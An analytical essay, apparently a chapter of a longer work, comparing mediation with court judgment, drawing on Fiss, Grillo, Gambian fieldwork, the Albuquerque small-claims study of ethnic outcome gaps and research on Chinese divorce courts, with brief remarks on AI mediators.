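According to Fiss, supporters of settlement imagine two neighbours of roughly equal strength who quarrel over property and turn to a stranger for help. If the neighbours can predict what the stranger will decide, they may as well agree on it themselves and save the expense. Fiss thinks this story misrepresents much of what courts do.

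Many lawsuits involve very unequal parties, such as an injured worker and a large corporation. Fiss argues that poverty lowers a settlement in three ways. The poorer party may not be able to afford the information needed to predict a trial's result. They may need money immediately and so accept less than the claim is worth. They may also be unable to pay for the lawsuit, especially if the richer party drives up the cost with procedural demands.

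Even a party who settles early suffers from the cost of a trial, because the other side can subtract it from the offer. Suppose that a tenant is certain to win back a $1,200 deposit but would have to spend $300 to do so. The landlord can offer the difference:

*1,200 − 300 = $900*

The tenant gains nothing by refusing. If the landlord would also have to spend $300, a trial would cost the landlord $1,500 in all, so the tenant could hold out for more than the deposit. Between equals, these pressures might cancel out. But a landlord who can spread legal costs over many flats is under less pressure to settle than a tenant who doesn't have $300, and will probably get a deal closer to $900.

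Fiss next questions consent, because the person who signs a settlement may not speak for everyone it binds. A chief executive may settle to hide evidence of bad management that shareholders would want to see, and a union president may settle to stay in power. In a class action, where one person sues on behalf of many, the representative is usually self-appointed. Fiss mentions a suit on behalf of everyone who bought a Cuisinart food processor over a ten-year period. A judge must approve such a settlement but can't ask every buyer, so he or she compares it with the likely result of a trial. By then, both sides want the deal approved, and nobody has much reason to point out its flaws.

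A settlement may also leave the court unable to manage what happens afterwards. Judges can supervise a school desegregation case for decades, but if the case settled before trial, they have no findings to consult when one side asks to change the terms. In 1960, a judge deciding whether to loosen an agreement with the big American meatpacking companies first had to work out what danger they had posed in 1920. Courts also hesitate to punish public officials for breaking what looks like a private bargain.

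Finally, Fiss argues that courts exist to interpret and enforce the values in the constitution and statutes, as well as to keep the peace between two parties. The parties to a school segregation case may settle and accept the result while the schools remain unequal. This objection applies even if both sides are rich, well advised and satisfied, because other people lose a ruling they could have used. If a landlord refunds the one tenant who challenges an unlawful cleaning charge, without a court ruling, every other tenant keeps paying it.

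Fiss expects supporters of settlement to reply that most lawsuits are not like this. He answers that unequal parties, doubtful consent, long supervision or the need for a ruling probably affect most of a modern court's cases, and that a desegregation suit matters more than a car accident suit anyway. He also rejects settling ordinary cases and trying important ones, because courts cannot tell from a case's subject how rich the parties are or whether the public needs a ruling.

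This is the weakest part of the argument. Fiss gives no count of such cases, and courts and mediators can look beyond a case's subject to whether a party has a lawyer, needs the money urgently or is challenging a standard contract. These checks would miss some cases but spare many people a trial that neither they nor the public needed.

### Prejudice and anger in informal talks

Richard Delgado and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Formality* (1985) that informal procedures make prejudice more likely to affect the result. This risk would remain even if both sides had plenty of money. Many people hold prejudices but also believe in equal treatment, and the setting influences which of the two guides their behaviour. In a courtroom, the robes and rituals remind people of the ideal of equality, the rules limit what they can bring up, and a higher court can correct a biased decision. A private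 conversation about personal matters has few of these checks.

The argument is plausible, but it predicts a difference in results that researchers need to measure, as some later did with small claims in Albuquerque. The formality of a courtroom can also intimidate people who have never been in one, which might cancel part of the benefit.

In 1991 the law professor and mediator Trina Grillo wrote about family mediation, which many American states required. In Nader's summary, Grillo argued that a mediator controls what counts as the problem and how people may talk about it. Many mediators discouraged talk of fault and the past, but a person's rights often depend on past events. A wife who gave up her career because her husband promised to support her can't explain what she is owed if the mediator allows only plans for the future.

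Grillo also objected to treating parents as formally equal without looking at their lives. If one parent does most of the caring but both have the same say, they have equal control but unequal responsibility. Mediators also discouraged anger, especially women's anger. The law required women to take part, so they could not avoid any of this. According to Nader, after the article appeared, professional mediators publicly vilified Grillo and she came under pressure to leave her post.

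The point about anger also applies to software. LLMediator offered to soften hostile messages, and Hale and Gratch counted a fall in sellers' anger as a benefit of their AI mediator. Calmer language may help two people negotiate over a basketball jersey, but in a custody dispute an angry sentence may be the only one in which a mother says what she fears, and a system that softens it may remove that information too. LLMediator at least let users send their original words. Much of Grillo's argument also depends on mediation being compulsory, so it is weaker against mediation that people choose and can leave.

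### Gambian mediators who take sides

Davidheiser (2006), in *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power*, answers Nader with evidence from two and a half years of fieldwork in the south-west of The Gambia. Many people there also dislike open conflict, but Davidheiser found that wives used this dislike to make others intervene in their marriages. They asked for mediation when their husbands neglected them, physically mistreated them or gave them too little money. Some received cash, a bed or a promise of better behaviour.

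Gambian mediators rarely act as neutral guides. They gave explicit advice in 66% of 121 cases that Davidheiser observed, and they often appealed to religion, custom and the parties' rights. Many of them advocated norms, in Waldman's terms. Wives often chose a friend of the husband as mediator because he had influence. One such friend, who had been helping the husband with money, threatened to stop helping and visiting him unless he changed. The husband met his wife's demands and, at the friend's suggestion, also helped her start a business, which she had not asked for.

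The Manjago, one of the ethnic groups in the study, use a procedure called *gulentuu*, in which relatives or other representatives of both spouses meet and usually decide who is to blame. They blamed the husband in 67% of the cases observed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that mediation serves the stronger party. But Davidheiser also describes the Manjago as people who seemed to enjoy quarrelling, so the figure is poor evidence about what happens where people value harmony. And in 33 marital cases from one of the studies, mediators told wives to be patient more often than they told husbands.

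Davidheiser argues that women would not turn to mediation unless they expected to gain from it, but they may expect only to do better than they would with the alternatives. Gambian wives generally saw divorce as a last resort and courts as damaging to relationships. For a wife, a bed and an apology could be the best available result even if she was owed more.

Davidheiser also doubts that Europeans brought harmony to the region. Land in West Africa was historically plentiful and labour scarce, so people gained wealth and status through their ties to others. Some Gambian farmers gave up compensation for damaged crops because they expected to need their neighbours' help later. "People do forgive for reasons", one villager said. An outsider who counted only the lost crops would wrongly conclude that these farmers had made a bad deal. But a poor farmer depends most on the neighbours' goodwill,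 and so is least able to risk it by insisting on payment.

### When the alternative is a bad court

Nader and Fiss compare mediation with what people could win by asserting their rights. Davidheiser replies that a Gambian villager may have no useful court to go to. The courts are few, expensive and still largely built on the British colonial system. After cows destroyed her child's garden, one woman chose mediation because she thought the government would "twist and turn" until nothing came of the case. Villagers called the state's forums *Mansa Kunda*, the king's domain, and preferred to deal with disputes themselves. As in Talea, this gave them some control over their own affairs.

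Courts in rich countries also fail poor people. Wealthier parties can hire better lawyers and pay experts to testify. Fiss concedes that money affects judgments, and that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings do not make the parties equal, because they choose which cases to take and keep a large part of the money. A judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outside groups to submit arguments, though Fiss expects these measures to help only a little. His main point is that judges at least try to keep wealth from deciding the case, whereas people who bargain accept its influence as normal.

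That difference matters only to tenants who can get before a judge. For a tenant who can't take time off work for a hearing, $600 through mediation is better than no refund. Mediation is harder to defend when the government is responsible for the lack of a usable court. Officials who promote mediation to save money, or make harmony a court policy as China has in divorce cases, can leave people with a choice between a poor settlement and nothing.

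Davidheiser suggests that weaker parties in other countries might also benefit from more directive mediators, but warns that the Gambian findings may not apply there. An AI mediator could copy part of the Gambian approach by telling a landlord that the lease does not allow a deduction for worn carpet. But it could not put pressure on the landlord the way the friend did by threatening to stop visiting. If the landlord ignores the explanation, the tenant still needs a court they can afford to use.

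## Mediated and judged small claims in Albuquerque

Delgado and colleagues predicted that prejudice would affect informal talks more than court hearings. If so, people from ethnic minorities should do worse in mediation than before a judge. Researchers tested this in the MetroCourt project at the small claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico. LaFree and Rack (1996) compared what claimants (the people suing) obtained in 312 cases that judges decided and 154 that the parties settled in mediation (*The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*). They knew of no earlier published study that had made this comparison for minorities.

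### Which cases went to a judge or a mediator

The court handled claims of up to $5,000. The researchers left out evictions, which rarely went to mediation, and cases that ended without a hearing or a mediation session. About a fifth of the disputes they kept were between landlords and tenants. The rest included debt collection, poor workmanship, private loans and car accidents.

The researchers picked newly answered claims at random for mediation, and the chief judge wrote to the parties with a date. LaFree and Rack (1995) describe this as random assignment in *Metro Court Project*, the archive of the data. But the parties could refuse, and claimants with lawyers refused more often than others. The judged cases came from the court's daily record of decisions. In 78 of the original 323 judged cases, the parties had already tried mediation and failed to agree.

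Of the 280 mediated cases, 94 ended without an agreement and 32 ended in something the researchers could not reliably convert into dollars, such as a repair or the return of property. They excluded both groups, which left 154 mediated cases. They also excluded 11 judged cases whose outcomes they could not reliably convert into dollars. In seven of the remaining cases they could not determine someone's ethnicity, so most of the results come from 306 judged cases and 153 mediated ones.

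These exclusions could by themselves make mediation look worse than court, because the mediated group contains only people who accepted what they were offered. Suppose a mediator gets a landlord to offer $300 of a $1,200 deposit. If the tenant accepts, the $300 counts as a mediated result. If the tenant refuses and later wins $1,000, that counts as a judged result, and the poor offer isn't counted. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (Wissler, 1995) avoided part of this problem in four courts around Boston by treating people who had tried mediation and then gone to trial as a separate group. Wissler concluded that differences between mediation and trial came more from the procedures than from the people and disputes, but the comparison was not about ethnicity.

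The Albuquerque mediators were 129 volunteers with at least 40 hours of training. They usually worked in pairs, and half of the sessions lasted more than 70 minutes. They were trained to focus on the process and not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court would probably decide.

### Money obtained and money claimed

The researchers measured each result with an outcome ratio:

*Outcome ratio = amount awarded or agreed ÷ amount claimed*

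A tenant who claims a $1,200 deposit and settles for $600 has a ratio of 0.5. Claimants want a high ratio and respondents (the people they sue) want a low one. The average ratio was 0.654 in court and 0.614 in mediation, not a significant difference.

The ratio doesn't show whether someone received what they were owed. If the tenant burnt a worktop that costs $200 to repair, and the landlord correctly pays back the remaining $1,000, the ratio is only 0.83. A group that tends to claim too much would have low ratios even if every result was correct.

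In the south-western United States, "Anglo" means a white person who is not Hispanic. The researchers counted everyone else as a minority, and 88% of the minority claimants were Hispanic. The average ratios for claimants were as follows:

| Claimants | Before a judge | In mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 0.735 | 0.712 |
| Anglo women | 0.601 | 0.689 |
| Minority women | 0.653 | 0.458 |
| Minority men | 0.553 | 0.398 |

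On a $1,000 claim, the gap between Anglo and minority men amounts to $182 in court and $314 in mediation. Anglo women did about as well as Anglo men in mediation, which doesn't support the fear that mediation disadvantages women in general. But these were small claims, not the divorce and custody cases that Grillo wrote about.

Respondents' results fit the prediction less well. In court, minority women paid 75.4% of the amount claimed and Anglo men paid 56.9%, a significant difference. In mediation, no group paid significantly more than Anglo men, and Anglo women paid the least, at 48.5%. The evidence that mediation made outcomes worse for minorities therefore concerns claimants rather than respondents.

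### What the other features of the cases explain

Minority claimants might have received less because they brought different kinds of cases. For example, the minority men who went before a judge claimed about $623 more than the Anglo men, and for each extra $1,000 claimed, the ratio in court fell by 0.079:

*0.623 × 0.079 = 0.049*

Larger claims thus account for about five cents of the gap on each dollar claimed. The researchers used regression to adjust for nine features at once: the size of the claim, whether the respondent had filed a counterclaim, the parties' earlier relationship, whether the case was about debt collection or a private matter, whether each side was an individual or a business, and whether each had a lawyer.

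The next table compares the other claimants with Anglo men. The figures before adjustment already account for the respondents' ethnicity and gender, so they differ slightly from the simple averages.

| Gap from Anglo men | Court, before | Court, after | Mediation, before | Mediation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority men | −0.197 | −0.080 | −0.381 | −0.197 |
| Minority women | −0.099 | −0.033 | −0.310 | −0.148 |
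| Anglo women | −0.143 | −0.050 | −0.005 | +0.028 |

After the adjustment, none of the gaps in court was statistically significant, for claimants or respondents. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 cents less per dollar claimed, a statistically significant gap. But the mediated group included only 27 such men, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 36 cents.

It would be easy to conclude that mediation treated minority men worse than court did, since the gap was significant in one and not in the other. That requires comparing the two gaps directly. They differ by 0.117, and the standard errors in the two regressions (0.083 and 0.064) give the uncertainty of that difference:

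*√(0.083² + 0.064²) ≈ 0.105*

If the true gaps were equal, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. LaFree and Rack say there is limited support for the idea that mediation increases ethnic gaps.

The choice of ratio matters too. Vidmar (1984), in *The Small Claims Court*, argued that researchers should consider how much of a debt the defendant admits. His version of the ratio covers only the part in dispute:

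*Vidmar's ratio = (amount obtained − amount admitted) ÷ (amount claimed − amount admitted)*

If the landlord admits owing $400 of the $1,200 and the tenant settles for $600, this ratio is 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. By this measure, claimants in Albuquerque did significantly worse in mediation (0.515) than in court (0.611). After the adjustment, minority women also received significantly less than Anglo men in mediation, but that change came from two cases in which the claimants were professional debt collectors.

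### Debt collectors and lawyers

Repeat players did well in both court and mediation. Debt-collection cases, which mostly pit a business against an individual, had ratios about 0.22 higher in court and 0.23 higher in mediation than otherwise similar cases. Having a lawyer for the claimant was associated with a ratio 0.28 higher in court, or $336 on a $1,200 claim, but only 0.04 higher in mediation, which could be due to chance. Four of the six measures of repeat-player advantage were statistically significant in court, and only one was in mediation. These results go against the worry that experienced parties gain most where there are few formal rules.

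These figures don't prove that experience or a lawyer caused the better results. Many debtors in collection cases admitted they owed the money, so a high ratio could be the correct result in those cases. Lawyers may also choose stronger cases. And because the researchers counted everything the respondent had to pay, including any legal fees, a lawyer could raise the ratio without leaving the client better off.

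Minorities and women were less likely than Anglo men to be repeat players. They were often individuals without a lawyer, and they brought fewer collection cases. Differences in case type therefore explain much of the gap in court, but that doesn't make the gap harmless, because if lawyers help, a judge who treats everyone alike will still tend to award more to people who can afford one.

Some repeat players chose mediation because they expected to collect more. One lawyer, an Anglo woman, explained, "I let them tell me how much they can afford." The court did not routinely back mediated agreements with an order, so she accepted weaker enforcement, and perhaps less money, in return for a promise the debtor was more likely to keep.

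The outcome ratio doesn't reflect this because it measures money promised, not money paid. *Small Claims*, a collection of research summaries from Resolution Systems Institute, includes a Maine study in which 70.6% of mediated settlements were paid in full, compared with 33.8% of judgments. At those rates, and ignoring partial payments, a $600 settlement would bring in about $424 on average and a $1,000 judgment about $338. But people who agree to settle may be more willing to pay anyway. In an Ontario court that Vidmar studied, defendants who admitted owing part of a debt were more likely both to settle and to pay than those who admitted owing nothing.

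### The mediators' own ethnicity

The gap between Anglo and minority claimants also depended on who mediated:

| Mediators | Anglo claimants | Minority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anglos | 0.715 (46 cases) | 0.374 (18 cases) |
| One Anglo, one minority | 0.759 (32 cases) | 0.406 (14 cases) |
| Two from minorities | 0.607 (27 cases) | 0.495 (16 cases) |

With two minority mediators, the remaining gap of 0.112 was not significant. LaFree and Rack write that such pairs produced lower ratios whatever the claimant's ethnicity, but their averages show minority claimants received more with these pairs and Anglo claimants less. The numbers are small, and they don't report how the mediation centre matched mediators to cases, so some of the pattern could come from differences between the disputes.

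Another result rests on even fewer cases. When two women mediated, the six minority women who brought claims obtained an average of 0.060, compared with 0.674 for everyone else. If one of the six had won her full claim, their average would have risen to about 0.2.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the ethnic gap. First, respondents admitted less to minority claimants before mediation and conceded less during it. Second, Anglo mediators seemed to treat Anglo claimants' demands for money as fixed and minority claimants' demands as negotiable. Third, minority claimants more often wanted something other than money. They accepted non-monetary settlements in 26.1% of cases, and Anglo claimants did so in 12.5%.

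Minority claimants also dropped their claims more often than Anglo claimants (16.7% against 5.7%). These percentages match 8 of the 48 minority claimants and 6 of the 105 Anglo claimants in the table. If the dropped claims were counted as zero, leaving them out would raise the averages to 0.51 for minority claimants and 0.74 for Anglo claimants. Most of the gap would remain, so it came mainly from people who settled for less.

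In one case, a Hispanic man accused his Anglo neighbours of vandalism. He had witnesses, and the neighbours had already confessed to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and then helped the neighbours work out what they wanted. In another case, a mediator described a claimant as less willing to negotiate because he took longer to drop his claim. All three mediators seem to have judged cooperation by how readily someone gave way, which disadvantages a person with a strong case.

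A norm-educating mediator, in Waldman's sense, could have told the neighbours that a confession and witnesses would matter to a judge. The Albuquerque mediators all had instructions not to do this, so the study can't show whether legal information would have narrowed the gap. The officials in Vidmar's Ontario court did advise people about likely judgments, and Vidmar argued that consumers and tenants fared as well in settlements as at trial. That is encouraging, but Vidmar compared different groups in a different court.

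### Satisfied with less money

The researchers also asked people how they felt about the result. According to Hermann, LaFree and colleagues (1993), in *MetroCourt Project Final Report*, minority women were the most satisfied with mediation, although they tended to receive less as claimants and pay more as respondents. White women paid less in mediation than in court and were the least satisfied. (One line of the report's online abstract swaps the roles and has minority claimants paying more. The averages in the 1996 article confirm that they received less.)

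Some of the satisfied women may have got what they wanted. A Hispanic jeweller sued an Anglo businessman over a damaged silver belt buckle and accepted a settlement that included no money. She told the researchers that she was not happy with it and had not felt comfortable confronting him, yet rated herself "very satisfied" with the outcome. She may have valued a polite ending more than the price of the buckle, or she may have expected little and been relieved that it was over. Her rating doesn't show which. Nobody had told her what a judge would probably award, so she had little to compare the settlement with.

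Other research suggests that people judge mediation partly by how it treats them. In the Maine study, people's sense of fairness was less closely related to the share of the claim they received in mediation than in court. *Process Matters* (Howe and Fiala, 2008) surveyed people in small claims mediations in New Mexico and linked satisfaction to the mediators' behaviour and skills. In an evaluation by the EEOC, the US agency that handles job discrimination complaints, 91% of complainants said they would use its mediation programme again, and willingness was high even among participants who had not got what they wanted. In Ontario, however, plaintiffs who won more of the disputed amount were more satisfied.

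This is a reason for developers of AI mediators not to rely on satisfaction scores to detect unfair deals. Parties who gave way too easily in the simulated Chinese disputes did report lower satisfaction, but in Albuquerque the women who were getting less money were the most satisfied, so a service that tracked only satisfaction would have counted their cases among its best results.

### Class and literacy in Oklahoma City

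A later study, Bernard's *Minorities, Mediation, and Method* (2008), reached a different conclusion about ethnicity. It reviewed law students' reports on about 300 small claims that they had mediated or observed in Oklahoma City between 2000 and 2004. About 125 of the claims involved a minority party, witness or mediator. After each session, the students wrote down whether ethnicity had played a discernible role and whether the parties seemed equally literate.

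They reported that ethnicity played no discernible role in about 90% of the cases involving minorities. Literacy and education, which Bernard treats as signs of social class, mattered more consistently. Some disputes had begun because a customer or tenant could not understand a contract, so the programme trained its mediators to read documents aloud and check that everyone understood them.

In one dispute, a Black woman owed money for car repairs and suspected that the garage had overcharged her. She kept changing her mind about a plan to pay in instalments, and finally refused it without a realistic idea of how she would fare without a deal. The judge then ordered her to pay the whole sum at once, and when she asked to go back to the mediator, it was too late. In another case, a car dealer offered to reduce a $6,000 debt to $2,000. The debtor refused, which baffled the mediator until she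 remembered that he planned to file for bankruptcy and thought he needed the larger judgment to qualify.

Bernard's evidence can't overturn the Albuquerque results. The students did not record how much money people obtained relative to their claims, and Bernard makes "no claim to statistical validity". Bernard also ran the mediation programme and taught the students. More importantly, mediators may not notice their own bias. The two mediators in the vandalism case blamed the claimant's personality and, if asked, might well have said that ethnicity played no role.

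The mix of cases also differed. In 55 of the 125 cases, a minority mediator worked with white parties. Only 34 had a white mediator and at least one minority party or witness, the combination closest to the one in which minority claimants did badly in Albuquerque.

LaFree and Rack also looked for effects of class by adding income, employment, education and earlier court experience to their regressions. None made a significant difference. This doesn't rule out an effect, because all of these were related to variables already in the analysis, such as having a lawyer. Someone with little education may lose money because they can't hire a lawyer or don't recognise a good defence.

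Both programmes prohibited mediators from giving legal advice. Bernard nevertheless concludes that lack of knowledge is the most harmful inequality, and that people need advice before mediation even if they can't afford a lawyer. A judge in Oklahoma City was also waiting to take over if mediation failed. Bernard argues that mediation can be fair in many small claims if it supports the judge's work rather than replacing it.

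### Later tests

Researchers have not settled the question since. *Role of Ethnic and Gender Differences in Mediated Conflicts* (1995) analyzed 27,852 community mediation cases in New York State, far more than in Albuquerque, and found that ethnicity and gender were related to the outcome. But both were also related to the type of dispute, the degree of violence and how close the parties were. The data included no judged cases for comparison, so they can't show whether a court would have done better.

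Shack (2018), in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, discusses a 2017 review of research on prejudice in mediation and similar procedures. The review's title ends with "We Still Don't Know". The reviewers found 38 attempts to test the role of prejudice in these procedures. The results conflicted, and the studies often had small samples or weak methods.

Craver (2017), in *Do Alternative Dispute Resolution Procedures Disadvantage Women and Minorities?*, argues that court is not clearly better for women and minorities, since judges and jurors also hold stereotypes, and that people who prepare well can negotiate good terms. The judges in Albuquerque showed no significant ethnic bias once the researchers adjusted for the type of case. But the unadjusted averages are more relevant to a claimant deciding where to take a dispute, who can't adjust for having no lawyer. For minority men, those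 averages were 0.553 before a judge and 0.398 in mediation, so court looks better, provided the respondent pays.

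## Divorce mediation in Chinese courts

In a contested Chinese divorce, the judge who tries to mediate a settlement also decides the case if mediation fails, whereas in Albuquerque the case went to a judge who had taken no part in the mediation. Ng and He (2014), in *Internal Contradictions of Judicial Mediation in China*, call the Chinese arrangement an extreme case of combining the roles of mediator and judge. Researchers who sat in on divorce trials found that judges who wanted a settlement often stopped talking about a husband's violence. But a study of more than 60,000 judgments found that judges also tended to ignore violence when they ruled.

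### From petition to judgment

Couples who agree to divorce can register it at a government office after a 30-day cooling-off period, introduced in 2021. If one spouse refuses, the other has to sue. Women file about 70% of divorce petitions, according to Sixth Tone's *Want a Divorce?*, an interview with the legal scholar Xin He.

At a divorce hearing, the judge investigates the facts, hears the arguments, makes a compulsory attempt at mediation and announces a decision. If mediation fails, the judge should grant the divorce when the couple's "mutual affection" has broken down. Long separation is one way to prove this. Domestic violence is another, and proof of it should be enough to entitle the victim to a divorce. Michelson (2022), in *How Judges Gaslight Domestic Violence Victims in Divorce Trials*, quotes a 2001 interpretation in which the Supreme People's Court tells judges not to deny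 a divorce when a spouse has committed this kind of wrong. Under the marriage law of the time, victims could also claim compensation, and judges could penalise a violent spouse when dividing the property.

The judge's double role makes it harder for a spouse to insist on an entitlement, because both spouses know that the person proposing the terms will write the judgment if they refuse. When the judge hints at how the case might end, the spouses can't easily tell a helpful prediction from a threat. In Goldberg's procedure for the coal industry, the mediator also predicted the ruling, but someone else made it.

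### How violence drops out of the conversation

For *In the Name of Harmony* (2013), He and Ng observed divorce trials and interviewed judges at length. They found that domestic violence often disappeared from the case during mediation, even after the judge had established that it took place.

Suppose a wife produces hospital records during the investigation, and the judge accepts that her husband beat her. When mediation begins, the judge turns to who will keep the flat, where the child will live and how much one spouse will pay the other. The judge doesn't mention the beatings again, because the husband would probably deny them again and might become too angry to sign anything. The couple then bargain as if the violence had not happened, and the wife may get no compensation for it.

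In the interview, Xin He adds that women often give up custody or property in exchange for their husband's consent to divorce. By law, a violent husband should pay more, but in these talks his anger can lead to him paying less. The simulated Chinese disputes settled far less often when the case summary mentioned misconduct, so a mediator who needs a settlement has a similar incentive not to bring it up.

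The title of the doctoral thesis *寧拆十座廟,不破一門婚* (2020) is a proverb that says it is better to tear down ten temples than to break up one marriage. The thesis analyses mediation conversations and describes how "neutral" judges weakened victims' complaints of violence. Xin He co-supervised it, so it isn't fully independent support. Studies of this kind can explain why judges drop the subject of violence, but they can't show how often this happens nationally or what the same women would have received in a judgment.

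### Ten thousand yuan to end a marriage

A companion study, He and Ng's *Pragmatic Discourse and Gender Inequality in China* (2013), quotes one mediation at length. The researchers spent about a month at a district court in the wealthy Pearl River Delta in 2011 and watched more than 20 trials. The quoted mediation did not involve violence, but it shows how a judge moves a conversation from past wrongs to settlement terms.

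A couple whom the researchers call Mr and Mrs Li had been married for 11 years and had a ten-year-old daughter. He earned about 1,800 yuan a month at the postal service, and she earned about 1,400 as a cleaner. They had spent much of their income on his family's debts, and soon after they paid them off, he asked for a divorce. Mrs Li said that he no longer needed her, and that his parents wanted a grandson she was too old to have. Neither had a lawyer.

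The judge asked Mr Li whether he would reconcile. When he refused, she spent about half an hour trying to persuade his wife to accept the divorce. He offered 10,000 yuan, less than six months of his pay, and the judge asked Mrs Li what sum would be fair. Mrs Li said she wanted the marriage, not the money. The judge told her that divorce was normal, that her husband would not come back even if the court refused the divorce, and that it would be more "rational" to make some demands. When Mrs Li brought up the grandson, the judge asked what she would gain by staying married.

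The judge had reasons to think she was helping. Mr Li had not committed any of the wrongs that require compensation, so a judgment might have given Mrs Li nothing for the lost marriage. He could also petition again after six months, with a better chance of success. A mediator who expects a divorce sooner or later may help the weaker spouse by getting her some money while she can still bargain with her consent.

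However, in the published exchange the judge did not mention an argument that might have helped Mrs Li. She had told the court that she and her husband still visited each other and had an active sex life, which He and Ng think a lawyer could have used to argue that their affection had not broken down. Mrs Li had no education and did not know to make the argument. She told the judge several times that she did not understand, and she rejected the deal the judge had advised her to accept. She then won the case, at least for the time being, because Mr Li had not proved that they had lived apart.

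### What judges decided when they ruled

Michelson's *Divorce Denials* (2022) examines judgments rather than mediation. It covers 54,200 decisions from Henan, a largely rural province, and 8,626 from Zhejiang, which is more urban, mostly from 2009 to 2016. All of them concern a first petition for divorce on which the court ruled, so they leave out the couples who settled. Judges denied most of these petitions, and they denied women's more often than men's:

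| Who asked for the divorce | Denied in Henan | Denied in Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 67% | 84% |
| Men | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone | 63% | 80% |

Denials also became more common in Henan. Courts there rejected 45% of women's first petitions in 2009 and 78% in 2015.

Nearly 40% of the women alleged domestic violence, often with police reports, hospital records, photographs or their husband's written apology. Under the 2001 rule, these petitions should have succeeded more often than others. In fuller sets of first petitions (57,502 from Henan and 51,573 from Zhejiang), judges denied 72% of those alleging violence in Henan and 86% in Zhejiang, somewhat more than average.

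Michelson used regression to estimate how much each feature of a case changed the chance of a denial while the others stayed the same. The following figures are in percentage points:

| Feature of the case | Henan | Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| The other spouse refuses to divorce, rather than consenting | +51 | +47 |
| The petitioner gives up property or custody | −32 | −23 |
| The petitioner claims that they have lived apart | −10 | −8 |
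| The petitioner submits evidence | −5 | −2 |
| The petitioner is a woman | +3 | +6 |
| The petitioner alleges violence | +1 | +1 |

Alleging violence therefore made almost no difference, and the one-point effect in Zhejiang could be due to chance. The other spouse's consent mattered most. Many judges treated a refusal as proof that affection had survived, so a violent husband could often block the divorce by opposing it. In 2010, a Zhejiang court called a couple's conflict minor, noted the husband's promise to correct his violent temper and advised them to communicate better.

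A computer program identified these allegations of violence from the text of the judgments, and some women may have had too little proof. Judges often cited lack of evidence. But in cases with an allegation of violence, only 18% of the judges' reasons contained any of 57 terms associated with violence, such as "injury", "threats" or "hospital". Judges granted fewer than 2% of these petitions because of the violence.

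Other factors explain part of the gap between women and men. Husbands refused to divorce more often than wives did. Men were also more likely to be seeking divorce from a missing spouse, and judges granted those petitions more readily. After Michelson adjusted for these and other differences, a gap of four points remained in Henan's rural courts and eight in Zhejiang's. The urban courts showed no significant gap.

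In Henan, almost one in five women who won a divorce had given up a claim to property or custody, compared with about one in ten men. The regression can't prove that these concessions caused the courts to grant the divorce. Still, spouses were much less likely to refuse the divorce when the petitioner had made a concession, which suggests that some women gave up property or custody to get their husband's consent, even in cases that ended in a judgment.

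This makes it harder to blame mediation alone for poor settlements. A wife who expects the judge to refuse the divorce has a low walk-away value, however strong her legal rights are. She may reasonably give up her share of the flat to get out of a dangerous marriage. She then gets less than she was legally entitled to, but the settlement may still be better than what the court would have given her. Petitioners who tried again after a refusal usually succeeded, but relatively few tried again. *Fight or Flight* (Michelson, 2022), another chapter of the same book, reports that violence sometimes escalated to serious assault or homicide after a court refused a divorce.

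### The incentives on judges

Judges answer to the same superiors whether they mediate or rule. In *Why Don't Chinese Divorce Courts Better Protect Women?*, Xin He groups the pressures on them into efficiency and stability. The law gives judges six months to finish an ordinary case and three months for a simplified one, but some court leaders shorten this to 90 or 20 days. Each court reports the share of its cases it has closed, and this figure can affect its leaders' promotions. Officials also count appeals, complaints to the authorities and "malicious incidents" such as protests and deaths. If someone turns violent over a ruling, the judge may take the blame.

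A settlement solves most of these problems. Neither spouse can appeal it, the judge doesn't have to write a judgment, and people are more likely to carry out terms they have accepted. He and Ng report that many courts, including the one where they watched the Lis, also required judges to mediate a certain percentage of their cases. Between 2002 and 2010, the share of family cases that ended in a judgment fell from 38% to 27%.

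When one spouse refuses to settle, the judge's next easiest choice is to deny the first petition. This closes the case quickly and avoids having to divide the property or decide custody. A court can even present the denial as a success. Human Rights Watch (2018) quotes a court in Guangxi that claimed to have "saved" a couple by refusing a divorce to a woman whose husband had held a kitchen knife to her throat in front of their child. The law often requires the hardest choice, which is to find that a husband was violent and grant a divorce he opposes.

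Courts' concern for stability also rewards people who might cause trouble. Xin He argues that judges sometimes take children away from their mothers because the judges see the fathers as the more immediate threat to stability. *The Judge as a Negotiator* (2021), a study of a civil judge in inland China, found a similar pattern outside divorce cases. The judge talked poor, inexperienced or timid people into settling, but often supported the claims of those who could put up political resistance. In Ury and colleagues' terms, power decided these cases, although everyone was supposedly discussing a compromise.

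The same concern about unrest can also work in a victim's favour. Xin He's *Threat to Family Stability or Social Stability?* (2025) compares how two courts handled requests for protection orders. Judges in an urban coastal court saw domestic violence as a threat to public order and helped people bring claims, while judges in a rural court saw it mainly as a matter of family stability. Telling judges to prevent unrest may therefore protect an abused wife or keep her in the marriage, depending on whether the judges worry more about further violence or about divorce.

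### The official case for mediation

The Supreme People's Court presents mediation as a way to keep families and society together. In December 2025 it published ten model family cases with the Ministry of Justice and the All-China Women's Federation. China Daily's *Authorities spotlight 10 landmark court cases to emphasize marital, family harmony* (2025) reports that the court called for more use of mediation, community resources and technology.

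There are good arguments for this policy. Parents who have to raise a child together may cope better with terms they chose themselves than with a ruling that one of them resents. Mediation can also provide things the law doesn't, such as the payment Mr Li offered. And the courts are very busy. According to Xinhua's *Chinese courts step up pre-litigation mediation in H1* (2026), they accepted nearly 21.32 million cases in the first half of 2026, while mediation before a lawsuit resolved 2.71 million disputes, 1.81 times as many as a year earlier. These totals cover every kind of case and don't show how many involved divorce or violence, or whether the terms were fair.

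The court has also taken a firmer public position on domestic violence, publishing eight cases in November 2025 to illustrate a policy of "zero tolerance". China Daily's *SPC highlights domestic violence cases to raise awareness* (2025) reports that the court rejected the view of domestic violence as merely a family dispute and confirmed that it includes psychological harm. According to the same newspaper's *Clarification of judicial authorities erases gray area for domestic abuse* (2025), the authorities made clear that the rules also protect unmarried partners who live together, giving examples including a woman whose boyfriend had whipped her with a charging cable.

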